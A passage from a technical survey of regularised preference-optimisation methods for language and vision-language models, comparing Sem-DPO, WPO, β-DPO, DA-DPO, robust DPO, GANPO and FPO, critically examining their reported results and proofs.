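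Huang and colleagues also had Google's Gemini compare answers from the different methods, and it preferred ACPO's to those of every other method. However, they instructed it to favour answers close in meaning to the chosen ones, which gives an advantage to any method that keeps the chosen answers likely.

Other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiments, because the roughly 320,000 preference pairs are proprietary. Many of the pairs were specific to images. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer with access to the image, and the model before preference training wrote the rejected one. Sometimes that model also saw the image, and sometimes it continued the opening of the chosen answer without it. Training on this second kind of pair directly penalises answers written without the image. It also lets a coefficient below 1 raise the likelihood of the shared opening, as supervised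 training would. ACPO might help less with pairs made in other ways.

The loss needs only implicit rewards and token counts, so the answer to all four questions is no for any model that generates tokens. A diffusion model produces pictures of a fixed size, so the length-based target would be a constant that the developer has to choose. Huang and colleagues report results only for models that answer in text about images, so ACPO is untested on text-only tasks, sound and image generation.

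## Weighting training pairs by meaning, difficulty or reliability

DPO-Shift and ACPO change the balance between the two outputs within a pair. A developer can instead keep the usual loss for each pair and change how much each pair counts. In the first section's template, this means choosing a weight $w$ and adding no penalty.

Weighting regularises training by determining which pairs have more influence when they conflict. Suppose one pair favours a faithful rewrite of a user's request, a similar pair favours an unfaithful one, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. With equal weights, the pairs cancel out and the model learns no preference. With weights of 0.82 for the faithful pair and 0.37 for the other, the model learns a margin of 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% preference for the faithful rewrite.

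However, with any positive weight, a pair's own loss is still lowest at an infinite margin. A model that can fit each pair separately will therefore fit the low-weight pairs too, only more slowly. A weight fixed in advance also can't prevent likelihood displacement, because it multiplies the losses of policies A and B from the first section by the same number.

### A weight for meaning

Sem-DPO, introduced in the first section, uses such a weight to stop a prompt rewriter from straying from the user's request. Given "Realistic robotic spider poster", a good rewrite adds details of style but keeps the spider. Mohamed and colleagues compare the original prompt $x$ with the chosen rewrite $y_w$:

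$$w = \exp\big(-\alpha\, d(x,y_w)\big), \qquad d(x,y_w) = 1-\cos\big(e(x),e(y_w)\big)$$

Here $e$ is a frozen text encoder, and $d$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors it produces. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

| | Weight at distance 0.1 | Weight at distance 0.5 |
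|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 2$ | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| $\alpha = 8$ | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The main experiments use $\alpha = 8$, which gives the closer rewrite about 24 times the weight of the more distant one. The rejected rewrite doesn't affect the weight.

The encoder and the pairs never change, so a developer can compute every weight before training. Mohamed and colleagues write that this adds no overhead, but they also report that training took about ten minutes longer than with DPO, which took an hour.

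### Sem-DPO's results

The training pairs came from 50,000 inputs, and $\beta$ was set to 0.05. Two of the test sets, DiffusionDB and Lexica, contain prompts similar to the training data, while COCO is used to test whether the method generalises to a different kind of prompt. The table shows the change from DPO to Sem-DPO. CLIP measures how well the image matches the original prompt, and HPSv2.1 and PickScore predict human preference.

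| | CLIP, user's own wording | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, COCO | 0.260 | 0.256 → 0.262 | 0.250 → 0.275 | 21.05 → 21.64 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.248 → 0.263 | 0.216 → 0.231 | 19.66 → 19.85 |
| Qwen-1.5B, Lexica | 0.268 | 0.255 → 0.273 | 0.223 → 0.237 | 20.11 → 20.29 |
| GPT-2, COCO | 0.260 | 0.240 → 0.264 | 0.231 → 0.258 | 20.60 → 21.43 |
| GPT-2, DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.243 → 0.253 | 0.217 → 0.218 | 19.66 → 19.75 |
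| GPT-2, Lexica | 0.268 | 0.242 → 0.260 | 0.216 → 0.225 | 20.06 → 20.13 |

Sem-DPO beat DPO in every comparison, but by less than the paper's abstract claims. The abstract gives gains of 8–12% in CLIP similarity and 5–9% in preference scores. The gains calculated from the paper's results are 2.3–9.8% for CLIP similarity, with only one of the six above 8%. They are 0.5–11.9% for HPSv2.1 and 0.4–4.0% for PickScore, so no PickScore gain reaches the claimed minimum of 5%.

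With Qwen, pictures made from Sem-DPO's rewrites matched the user's request slightly better than pictures made from the request itself, but with GPT-2 they matched it less well on DiffusionDB and Lexica. Mohamed and colleagues also compared the GPT-2 version with two specialised prompt rewriters, Promptist and BeautifulPrompt. On DiffusionDB, Promptist scored higher than the GPT-2 version on both preference measures but had a lower CLIP score.

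In prompt-by-prompt comparisons, Sem-DPO beat DPO on CLIP 53.5% of the time and lost about a third of the time. It won 57.2% of comparisons on PickScore and 67.3% on HPSv2.1. The larger lead on predicted preference is a little surprising, since Sem-DPO was designed to preserve meaning. This may be because both preference scores also depend on the prompt, so an image that ignores it scores lower on them too.

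The CLIP results may overstate how well the method works. The description of the experiments doesn't name the encoder used to compute the weights, but a note on ethics mentions CLIP embeddings. If the weights came from CLIP, the same model was used to help select the training data and then to evaluate the result. The overlap is only partial, since the weight compares two texts and the test compares a text with a picture. Human ratings would have shown whether the CLIP results are inflated.

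Mohamed and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and found that values of 1 and 2 gave modest gains over DPO. CLIP similarity peaked at about 0.272 with $\alpha = 4$, was about 0.270 at 8 and fell to 0.266 at 15. At 15, so few pairs keep much weight that the model has little to learn from. The paper recommends 8 for maximising preference, but a few lines later calls 4 the best value for both meaning and preference.

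Two comparisons are missing. One is with a hard filter that discards distant pairs, which would show whether the gradual weight matters. The other is with DPO using smaller updates, which is needed because the weights don't average to one. At $\alpha = 8$ they shrink the whole loss, which with some optimisers has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

### What the two propositions prove

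The paper offers two theoretical results. The first concerns the hard filter, which keeps a pair if its distance is at most a threshold $\tau$ and discards it otherwise. Mohamed and colleagues claim that the filtered loss and the Sem-DPO loss differ by at most

$$M\big(1-e^{-\alpha\tau}\big)$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the DPO loss of any one pair.

The proof covers only the pairs that the filter keeps. The filter gives these pairs a weight of 1, which differs from Sem-DPO's weight by at most $1-e^{-\alpha\tau}$, at the threshold. Just above the threshold, the filter's weight drops to 0 while Sem-DPO's is still about $e^{-\alpha\tau}$. This second gap is larger whenever $\alpha\tau$ is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. At $\alpha\tau = 0.3$, for example, the proposition bounds the difference at 0.26$M$, but the true difference is about 0.74$M$ if every pair lies just above the threshold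 and has a loss of $M$.

The error is clear when $\alpha = 0$, because Sem-DPO is then the same as DPO and the proposition would imply that filtering has no effect on the loss.

A correct bound takes the larger of the two gaps, so it is always at least half of $M$. With $\alpha = 8$ and a threshold of 0.5, it is 0.98$M$, which rules out almost nothing. A gradual weight may still be a sensible substitute for a filter, but this result gives no reason to think the two behave alike.

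The second proposition is the basis for the abstract's claim that Sem-DPO keeps rewritten prompts within a "provably bounded neighborhood" of the original. Let $G(y)$ be the picture that the generator makes from the rewrite $y$, and let $E$ be the image encoder that shares a space with $e$. The proposition is

$$\|e(x)-E(G(y))\| \;\le\; \|e(x)-e(y)\| + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between any prompt and its own picture. This is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It holds for every pair of prompts, whether or not anyone has trained a model. To bound the drift, the proof would have to limit $\|e(x)-e(y)\|$ for the prompts that the trained policy writes, and nothing in it does. The weight only reduces the influence of distant examples in the training data.

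The proposition also assumes that $\epsilon$ is small, but pictures made from the users' own prompts had a CLIP score of about 0.26. If that is a plain cosine similarity, the unit-length vectors for prompt and picture are 1.22 apart, while unrelated vectors at right angles are only 1.41 apart. A rewrite at a cosine distance of 0.1 adds another 0.45, which brings the bound to about 1.66, so a completely unrelated picture would satisfy it.

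### When a good output resembles its input

Sem-DPO has only one of the four possible requirements, the outside encoder. This encoder must place inputs and outputs in the same space, which is easy for two English sentences and harder for, say, a spoken question and a written answer.

The method also assumes that a good output means much the same as its input. This holds for prompt rewriting and paraphrasing, and mostly for translation if the encoder handles both languages, but not for question answering. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the correct answer, "Canberra", may be further from the question than a rambling reply that repeats its words. The weight would then favour pairs whose chosen answers echo the question.

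Safety training would suffer more, because Sem-DPO would give almost no weight to pairs that teach the model to refuse a dangerous request when the chosen output is a short refusal, which shares little meaning with the request. A developer could compare the chosen output with a trusted reference answer instead of the input, but someone would have to supply that reference, so the answer to question (d) would become yes.

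### Weights from the policy's own probabilities

A weight need not come from an encoder. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, take it from the policy. Their concern is that public preference data usually contain answers written by other models, some of which the policy would almost never produce. DPO counts these pairs as much as any others. *WPO* stands for Weighted Preference Optimization, and it multiplies each pair's loss by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, where

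$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

This is the policy's typical probability per token. Training treats it as a constant at each step, so the model can't lower the loss by making the answers improbable.

The reasoning starts with an imaginary procedure in which the policy writes two answers to a prompt and the developer keeps them only if that exact pair appears in the labelled data. Repeated indefinitely, this would select each pair in proportion to the product of the two answers' probabilities. Those products are far too small and variable to use for whole texts, so Zhou and colleagues average over the length.

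On some prompts, the policy spreads its probability over many possible tokens, so even its own answers get low weights. To correct this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, that average is 38%, and dividing by it gives 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53.

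Unlike Sem-DPO's weights, these change during training, so they can modestly slow a fall in the answers' likelihood. If policies A and B from the earlier example have answers of 100 tokens each, then without the correction for uncertainty, policy A's pair has 90% of its initial weight, while policy B's has 55% because both of its answers have become less likely. The lower weight slows policy B's decline but does not reverse it.

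Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and repeated each run with five random seeds. Their weighting raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a Mistral-7B model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the correction for uncertainty, the Mistral model reached 22.0%. The same weighting raised IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%, but raised SimPO, which uses no reference model, only from 21.5% to 21.9%.

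Weighting pairs by only the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as using both answers' probabilities, but using only the chosen answer's probability was usually worse than plain DPO. This makes sense because lowering the probability of an answer that the policy never gives achieves little, whereas the policy can learn something new from a good answer it would not have written. The best results came from data that included answers by GPT-4-Turbo alongside the policy's own.

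*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO does not correctly adjust for data from other models, but finds that it still consistently improves on DPO. WPO's length averaging alone invalidates the derivation. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 37%, the derivation gives a factor of about $10^{-43}$, while WPO uses 0.37. It is therefore safer to regard WPO as a useful heuristic.

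The method needs no encoder or extra labels, but it does need the token probabilities themselves, not just their ratio to the reference model's. The denoising errors in Diffusion-DPO therefore cannot simply replace these probabilities.

### Changing β from batch to batch

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjust $\beta$, the strength of the KL constraint, instead of multiplying the loss by a weight. An experiment with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, on Anthropic's collection of dialogues motivated this choice. When the two answers in each pair were of similar quality, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with much weaker ones, a higher $\beta$ tended to help.

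Their method therefore sets $\beta$ anew for each batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha(\bar m - m_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar m$ is the batch's average margin, $m_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a batch whose average margin is 1 above the running average gets a $\beta$ of 0.15. A filter also draws 80% of each batch for training, favouring pairs with margins close to the average.

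GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. The table gives the share that the models won.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing $\beta$ only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filter only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Setting $\beta$ separately for each pair made results worse. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with DPO, 34.9% with $\beta$ set per batch and 16.8% with $\beta$ set per pair. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers, whose extreme margins produce extreme values of $\beta$. These values can be negative. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a pair whose margin is 2 below the average would get a $\beta$ of −0.02, and training would then push the model towards the rejected answer. Margins averaged over 64 pairs rarely deviate that much.

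The answer to all four questions is no, because the method uses only DPO's margins. A developer could apply it to a diffusion model using denoising errors, although the published tests cover only text.

### Difficulty scored by pretrained models

Per-pair values of $\beta$ can work if they stay within narrow limits. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, use them for models that read images and text, where they found that DPO fits easy pairs quickly and learns little from hard ones. They judge difficulty before training with two pretrained models:

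- CLIP measures how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected answer does.
- LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes answers about images, measures how much more probable the chosen answer is, given the image and the question.

They convert each difference to a rank-like score between 0 and 1 and average the two scores, giving more weight to the model that matches the preference labels more often. The multiplier for $\beta$ is this average plus 1, so it ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest.

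This down-weights easy pairs, as Qiu and colleagues say, but only after the first part of training. The gradient with respect to a pair's log-ratios has size $\beta\sigma(-m)$. Every margin $m$ starts at zero, so doubling $\beta$ initially doubles the gradient. The larger $\beta$ then makes the margin grow faster and the gradient shrink sooner. With their base $\beta$ of 0.2, an easy pair's gradient is smaller than a hard pair's once the difference in log-ratios passes 4.4, and less than a third as large when the difference reaches 10.

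The training data were 180,000 pairs from BPO, an existing collection. In the table, AMBER gives the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, and SeedBench and GQA test general understanding of images.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | SeedBench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.4% | 66.1% | 62.0% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 57.8% | 45.3% |
| DA-DPO, CLIP score only | 31.9% | 63.8% | – |
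| DA-DPO, LLaVA score only | 29.9% | 64.3% | – |
| DA-DPO, both scores | 28.0% | 64.8% | 59.8% |

DPO badly damaged the model's general abilities, and DA-DPO prevented most of that damage while reducing hallucination further. Discarding the easiest pairs did not have the same effect. Removing 10%, 25% or 50% of them gave a SeedBench accuracy between 50% and 52%, lower than with all the data.

However, a simpler explanation may be that DA-DPO uses a higher $\beta$ on average. Its multiplier averages about 1.5, so its average $\beta$ is about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for DPO. A higher $\beta$ on every pair would also hold the model closer to its starting point and might protect its general abilities. The ablations do not include plain DPO at 0.3, and the DPO figures for this model come from a version that BPO's developers trained.

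Under question (c), DA-DPO counts as depending on outside models. But in this experiment LLaVA-1.5-7B was also the model being trained, so its score came from the reference model that DPO keeps anyway. In the row that uses only this score, DA-DPO gets most of the benefit without any outside encoder. However, the score adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a pair can look easy just because its rejected answer is longer.

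### Difficult pairs and wrong labels

A pair can look difficult because its two answers are close in quality or because someone labelled it wrongly. Weighting should give the close pairs more influence and the mislabelled ones none.

Qiu and colleagues divided their data into quarters by estimated difficulty and trained on each separately. The hardest quarter by LLaVA's score gave the highest hallucination rate on AMBER, 35.4% compared with 30.5–32.4% for the others. They suspect that some of the "rejected" answers in that quarter were correct. Wu and colleagues lower $\beta$ for batches with small margins to learn more from them. In a separate test, however, they got the best results by discarding the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients. These pairs have the smallest margins and are the most likely to have reversed labels.

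The policy's raw probabilities may be a poor guide for weighting training pairs. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, found that the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's dialogues differed very little. They add that a high probability may only mean that an answer is a stock phrase, such as "That's a great question". They therefore measure how closely an answer relates to its prompt by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the prompt from its log-probability with the prompt.

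RMiPO uses this measure to set a target margin for each pair and drops the reference model. Its reported results are better than those of earlier methods, with 15–20% less training overhead. But it sets the largest target when the rejected answer looks at least as relevant as the chosen one. This helps the model learn from a hard example if the label is correct, but a wrong label on such a pair pushes the model hardest in the wrong direction.

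*ROPO* (2024) instead gives less weight to pairs whose labels look uncertain. It cites estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong or ambiguous. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), also reweights pairs to reduce the effect of reversed labels, with one added parameter that controls how much the weights differ. Neither method requires new labels, but both risk discarding the hard examples that DA-DPO is designed to keep.

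### Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses

A developer can also allow for wrong labels without guessing which ones they are. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random, and write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss of a pair. *Label smoothing* mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

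This is the conservative DPO of the first section, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives its 90% target. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the result is biased, because its average over random reversals does not equal the loss on the true labels. They subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

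If the true label gives a margin of $m$, this loss uses $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$. When we average over the two cases, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, leaving $\ell(m)$.

DPO pulls each pair towards a larger margin with strength $\sigma(-m)$. Label smoothing reduces this pull to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, while rDPO increases it to $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the pull when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

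| Margin | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

Label smoothing limits the margin, so it is a regulariser in the ordinary sense. With rDPO, the pull never falls below 0.125, and the loss of a single pair decreases without limit as its margin grows. Like DeDPO, rDPO therefore depends on the model treating similar pairs alike. If the model memorises each pair separately, it will overfit more than with DPO.

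Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of policy and data with good coverage, the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. This is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, making up for 40% noise takes 25 times as much data. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, they report that rDPO withstood added noise better than both DPO and label smoothing.

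Some preference labels are more likely to be wrong than others, although it is convenient to assume that all are reversed at random at the same rate. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile annotators among the causes of errors. People presumably also make more mistakes on near ties than on obvious cases. A single value of $\varepsilon$ therefore corrects some pairs too much and others too little.

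Both losses use only DPO's margins, so they work with any generator that DPO does, but the developer has to choose $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that $\varepsilon$ is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, which means retraining the model for each candidate value. Measuring $\varepsilon$ directly would take fewer training runs, but people would have to relabel some of the pairs, which would change the answer to question (d) to yes.

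## Penalties on the model's internal representations

A KL penalty does not measure what a text means. If training makes a chatbot say "Good morning to you" instead of "Hi there", the KL divergence can rise a lot even though the user hardly notices. By contrast, "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by only one letter but means nothing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use these examples to argue that a regulariser should compare hidden states instead of probabilities. Hidden states come from the policy and the reference model themselves, whereas Sem-DPO used an outside encoder to capture meaning.

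### How GANPO works

Jiang and colleagues' method, GANPO, adds a penalty to an existing preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda\, D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the distributions of the final-layer hidden states in the policy and the reference model, and $\lambda$ is 1. The KL divergence can't serve as $D$, because it requires the probability density of each hidden state, which neither model provides.

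GANPO avoids this problem by using an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. In a GAN, a second network called the *discriminator* learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. GANPO treats the reference model's hidden states as the real examples and the policy's as the generated ones, and uses how well a discriminator can separate them as a measure of how far apart they are.

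Each training step has three parts:

1. Both models read both answers in a pair. This gives four sets of hidden states: $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^+$ and $h_\theta^+$ for the chosen answer, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^-$ and $h_\theta^-$ for the rejected one.
2. Two discriminators update. The positive one learns to score $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^+$ above $h_\theta^+$, and $h_\theta^+$ above $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^-$. The negative one learns to score $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^-$ above $h_\theta^-$, and $h_\theta^-$ above $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^+$.
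3. The policy updates to lower the preference loss and to raise its own scores from both discriminators.

Ordinary GANs are unstable in training, so Jiang and colleagues use a *relativistic* version, which judges each score against the other model's average. Let $C(h)$ be a discriminator's raw score, and let $m_\theta$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the average scores of the policy's and the reference model's states. The estimated probability that a state comes from the reference model is

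$$\tilde D(h) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(C(h)-m_\theta\big) & \text{if } h \text{ comes from the reference model}\\ \sigma\big(C(h)-m_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) & \text{if } h \text{ comes from the policy}\end{cases}$$

For each comparison, the discriminator minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\tilde D(h_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-\tilde D(h_\theta)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the positive discriminator gives every reference state for the chosen answers a score of 1.2 and every policy state a score of 0.2. Then $\tilde D$ is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ for the reference states and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ for the policy states. The discriminator's loss is $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.63$, compared with 1.39 if it could not distinguish the two models. The difference, 0.76, is the estimated divergence.

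The policy minimises $\log(1-\tilde D(h_\theta))$, which is −0.31 in this example. If its score rose to 1.2, the value would fall to −0.69.

### What the penalty measures

The slope of the policy's term with respect to its score has size $\tilde D(h_\theta)$, which is 0.5 when the policy and reference model score equally, 0.27 when the policy is 1 point behind and below 0.01 when it is 5 points behind. The pull towards the reference model can therefore weaken as the policy becomes easier to distinguish from the reference model, a familiar weakness of the original GAN loss. A squared distance pulls harder the further the policy moves. GANPO may still restrain a policy that has moved a long way, because the pull also depends on how steeply the discriminator's score changes with the hidden state.

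The penalty also affects the policy at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The discriminators can't separate the two models yet, but their second comparison already trains them to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Raising the policy's scores then moves its states for chosen answers away from its states for rejected ones. GANPO thus partly acts as additional preference training, which may explain why it ended with larger margins than plain DPO. A penalty that only held the policy near the reference model would probably shrink them.

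Jiang and colleagues prove that their divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The proof assumes the discriminator is the best possible at telling the two models apart, so it doesn't cover discriminators that also learn the second comparison.

The greetings example doesn't fully fit the method, because the final hidden state is only one multiplication away from the raw next-token scores, as described in the section on keeping the chosen output likely. A policy that now opens with "Good" instead of "Hi" must have changed that hidden state, unless training changed the token vectors. Any tolerance for paraphrase has to come from the discriminators, which evaluate whole answers. They evaluate only answers from the preference data, so they can't directly detect probability moving to answers outside it.

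### GANPO's results

Jiang and colleagues trained two language models on UltraFeedback and added GANPO to DPO and to SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Gemma2-2B-it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.79% | 32.34% |
| DPO with GANPO | 29.69% | 33.87% |
| SimPO | 36.03% | 48.31% |
| SimPO with GANPO | 36.74% | 50.48% |

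GANPO scored higher in all four comparisons, and average answer length barely changed. The gains were only 0.7 to 2.2 points, and Jiang and colleagues give no standard errors. For comparison, the standard errors in the PEPO experiments, which also used 805 prompts, were 1.2 to 1.6 points. On four tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy, GANPO's scores differed from DPO's by less than 0.4 points.

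Whether there was any gain depended on the discriminator's design. Both discriminators in the main experiments are small transformers that process the hidden states of the whole answer in order. On Gemma, replacing them with a fixed squared-error measure gave a win rate of 27.03%, and using a simpler feed-forward network gave 27.52%, both slightly below plain DPO's 27.79%. Comparing hidden states is therefore not enough by itself to improve the model. Testing the transformer version without the second comparison would separate the effect of regularisation from that of the extra preference signal.

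GANPO's advantage over DPO was clearer at higher *temperatures*, which make the model choose its words more randomly. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, DPO's accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions about format, fell by nearly 20%, while GANPO's fell much less. On AlpacaEval prompts, scored by an automatic judge, GANPO's lead also widened at temperatures of 1 and above. These tests used only the smaller model and didn't include DPO with a larger $\beta$, which might also have made the model less sensitive to temperature.

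Jiang and colleagues also compared the discriminator with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, by measuring how well each one's scores correlated with those of a stronger scorer. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation was 0.59 for the discriminator and 0.14 for the reward model. At 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50. Text sampled at these temperatures is often garbled, so the discriminator may have done well mainly by recognising garbled text, which is easier than judging good answers.

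How much GANPO lengthens training depends on the loss it is added to. It increased DPO's training time by 4% on Gemma and 5% on Llama. It increased SimPO's by 50% and 34%, respectively, presumably because it brings back the reference model that SimPO was designed to avoid. The discriminators are used only during training, so they don't slow down the finished model.

### Is GANPO modality-agnostic?

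Jiang and colleagues call GANPO "inherently modality-agnostic" because it works on representations instead of tokens. They write this when proposing future work on vision-language models, which read images and text. Their experiments use only text, and no test on vision-language models appears to have followed.

The formula would need no change for a model that reads images and writes text. It has final-layer hidden states for every answer, and the discriminators learn from the same preference pairs as the policy. The answer to all four questions from the first section is therefore no, although the developer has to design and train two more networks. However, GANPO might not make such a model use the image. If the reference model already relies too much on the wording, the penalty favours hidden states that reflect the same reliance.

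A diffusion model would need more work. Its internal states form a grid instead of a sequence and change with the amount of noise at each step, so the discriminator would have to handle both. The loss carries over to a new kind of generator more easily than the discriminator that made it effective. Two simpler designs failed to improve on DPO even for text, so a developer can't assume that a discriminator built for text will work on pictures.

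### Constraints on sparse features

Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of features, most of them zero:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. After training, one feature may respond to French and another to requests for code.

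Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, use such a dictionary to make regularisation cheaper. An earlier method, TDPO, computes the KL divergence at every token, which for Gemma means about 262 million probabilities for a text of 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues' method, FPO, instead averages each feature over the answer and measures

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(\bar c_{\theta,i}-\bar c_{\mathrm{ref},i}\big)^2$$

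where $\bar c$ is a feature's average strength and $I_k$ contains the strongest features in either model. The loss uses DPO's margin, with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length, and subtracts

$$\delta = \alpha\beta\,\big[D(y_l) - D(y_w)\big]$$

Training treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant, so the penalty limits changes in how the policy represents the rejected answer but not the chosen one. As with DPO-Positive's penalty, a policy can offset this penalty by widening the margin.

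The reference model and the data never change, so Yin and colleagues compute the reference features and probabilities once and store them. Training then runs without the reference model in memory and uses about 17% less memory than the stronger version of TDPO.

Yin and colleagues also prove that a small squared error in the features limits the KL divergence. The proof applies to one token at a time, whereas FPO averages each feature over the answer before comparing the models. If a feature has strengths of 0 and 4 on two tokens in the reference model, and 4 and 0 in the policy, both averages are 2 and the penalty is zero. The proof also assumes that the dictionary reconstructs hidden states accurately. Preference training could change the policy in directions that the dictionary doesn't cover, and the penalty would miss those changes.

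On AlpacaEval 2.0, where 50% is a tie, FPO's length-adjusted win rate against DPO was 51.7% on Gemma-2-2B and 51.0% on Gemma-2-9B. With 805 prompts, neither result is clearly different from a tie. In another test on the smaller model, FPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.2%, and SimPO with an ordinary KL penalty had 50.6%. Lower memory use is therefore a stronger reason to use FPO than better answers. The choice of layer also matters. The policy ranked 64.1% of pairs correctly with features from one late layer, but only 51.4% when Yin and colleagues constrained three layers at once.

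Unlike a KL penalty, a dictionary makes it possible to constrain some features and leave others free. Without any constraint, jailbreak attacks on the trained model succeeded 30% of the time. The rate rose to 80% when Yin and colleagues constrained features related to safety, probably because the model could no longer learn to use them. When they instead constrained features related to harmful content, the rate was 5%. To find these features, they needed example texts for each subject, so this use of FPO requires data beyond the preference pairs.

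Even the basic version needs a dictionary trained for the specific model and layer, so the answer to question (c) is yes. Yin and colleagues chose Gemma because Gemma Scope, a public collection, already supplies dictionaries for every layer. A developer with another model may have to train one. The formula is the same for any modality, but a dictionary learned from text alone would probably represent image content poorly, so a vision-language model would need one trained on images too.

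Other methods change internal states directly. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains a small adapter with the SimPO loss to adjust the strengths of sparse features, so it also needs a dictionary. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs no dictionary. It switches off parts of the model one at a time to see which ones affect a preference, then trains controllers with 256 to 16,384 parameters to adjust hidden states at a few of those points. The model's weights stay frozen, so removing the controllers restores the original model exactly. The design limits the change without a penalty. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report results competitive with DPO on three text tasks, but a developer has to repeat the search for each new preference.

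### Embeddings from outside the model

Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Kernels*, also aim to add meaning to DPO, but their representations come from jina-embeddings-v3, an outside text encoder. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the encoder's similarity scores between the prompt and each answer, their objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\kappa\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \gamma\log\frac{s_w}{s_l}\right)\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

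The number $\gamma$ sets the influence of the similarity scores, and $\kappa$ is a *kernel*, here a function that reshapes the sum. Das and colleagues offer four kernels and seven divergence measures, giving 28 combinations. They also offer a mixture of the kernels with learned weights.

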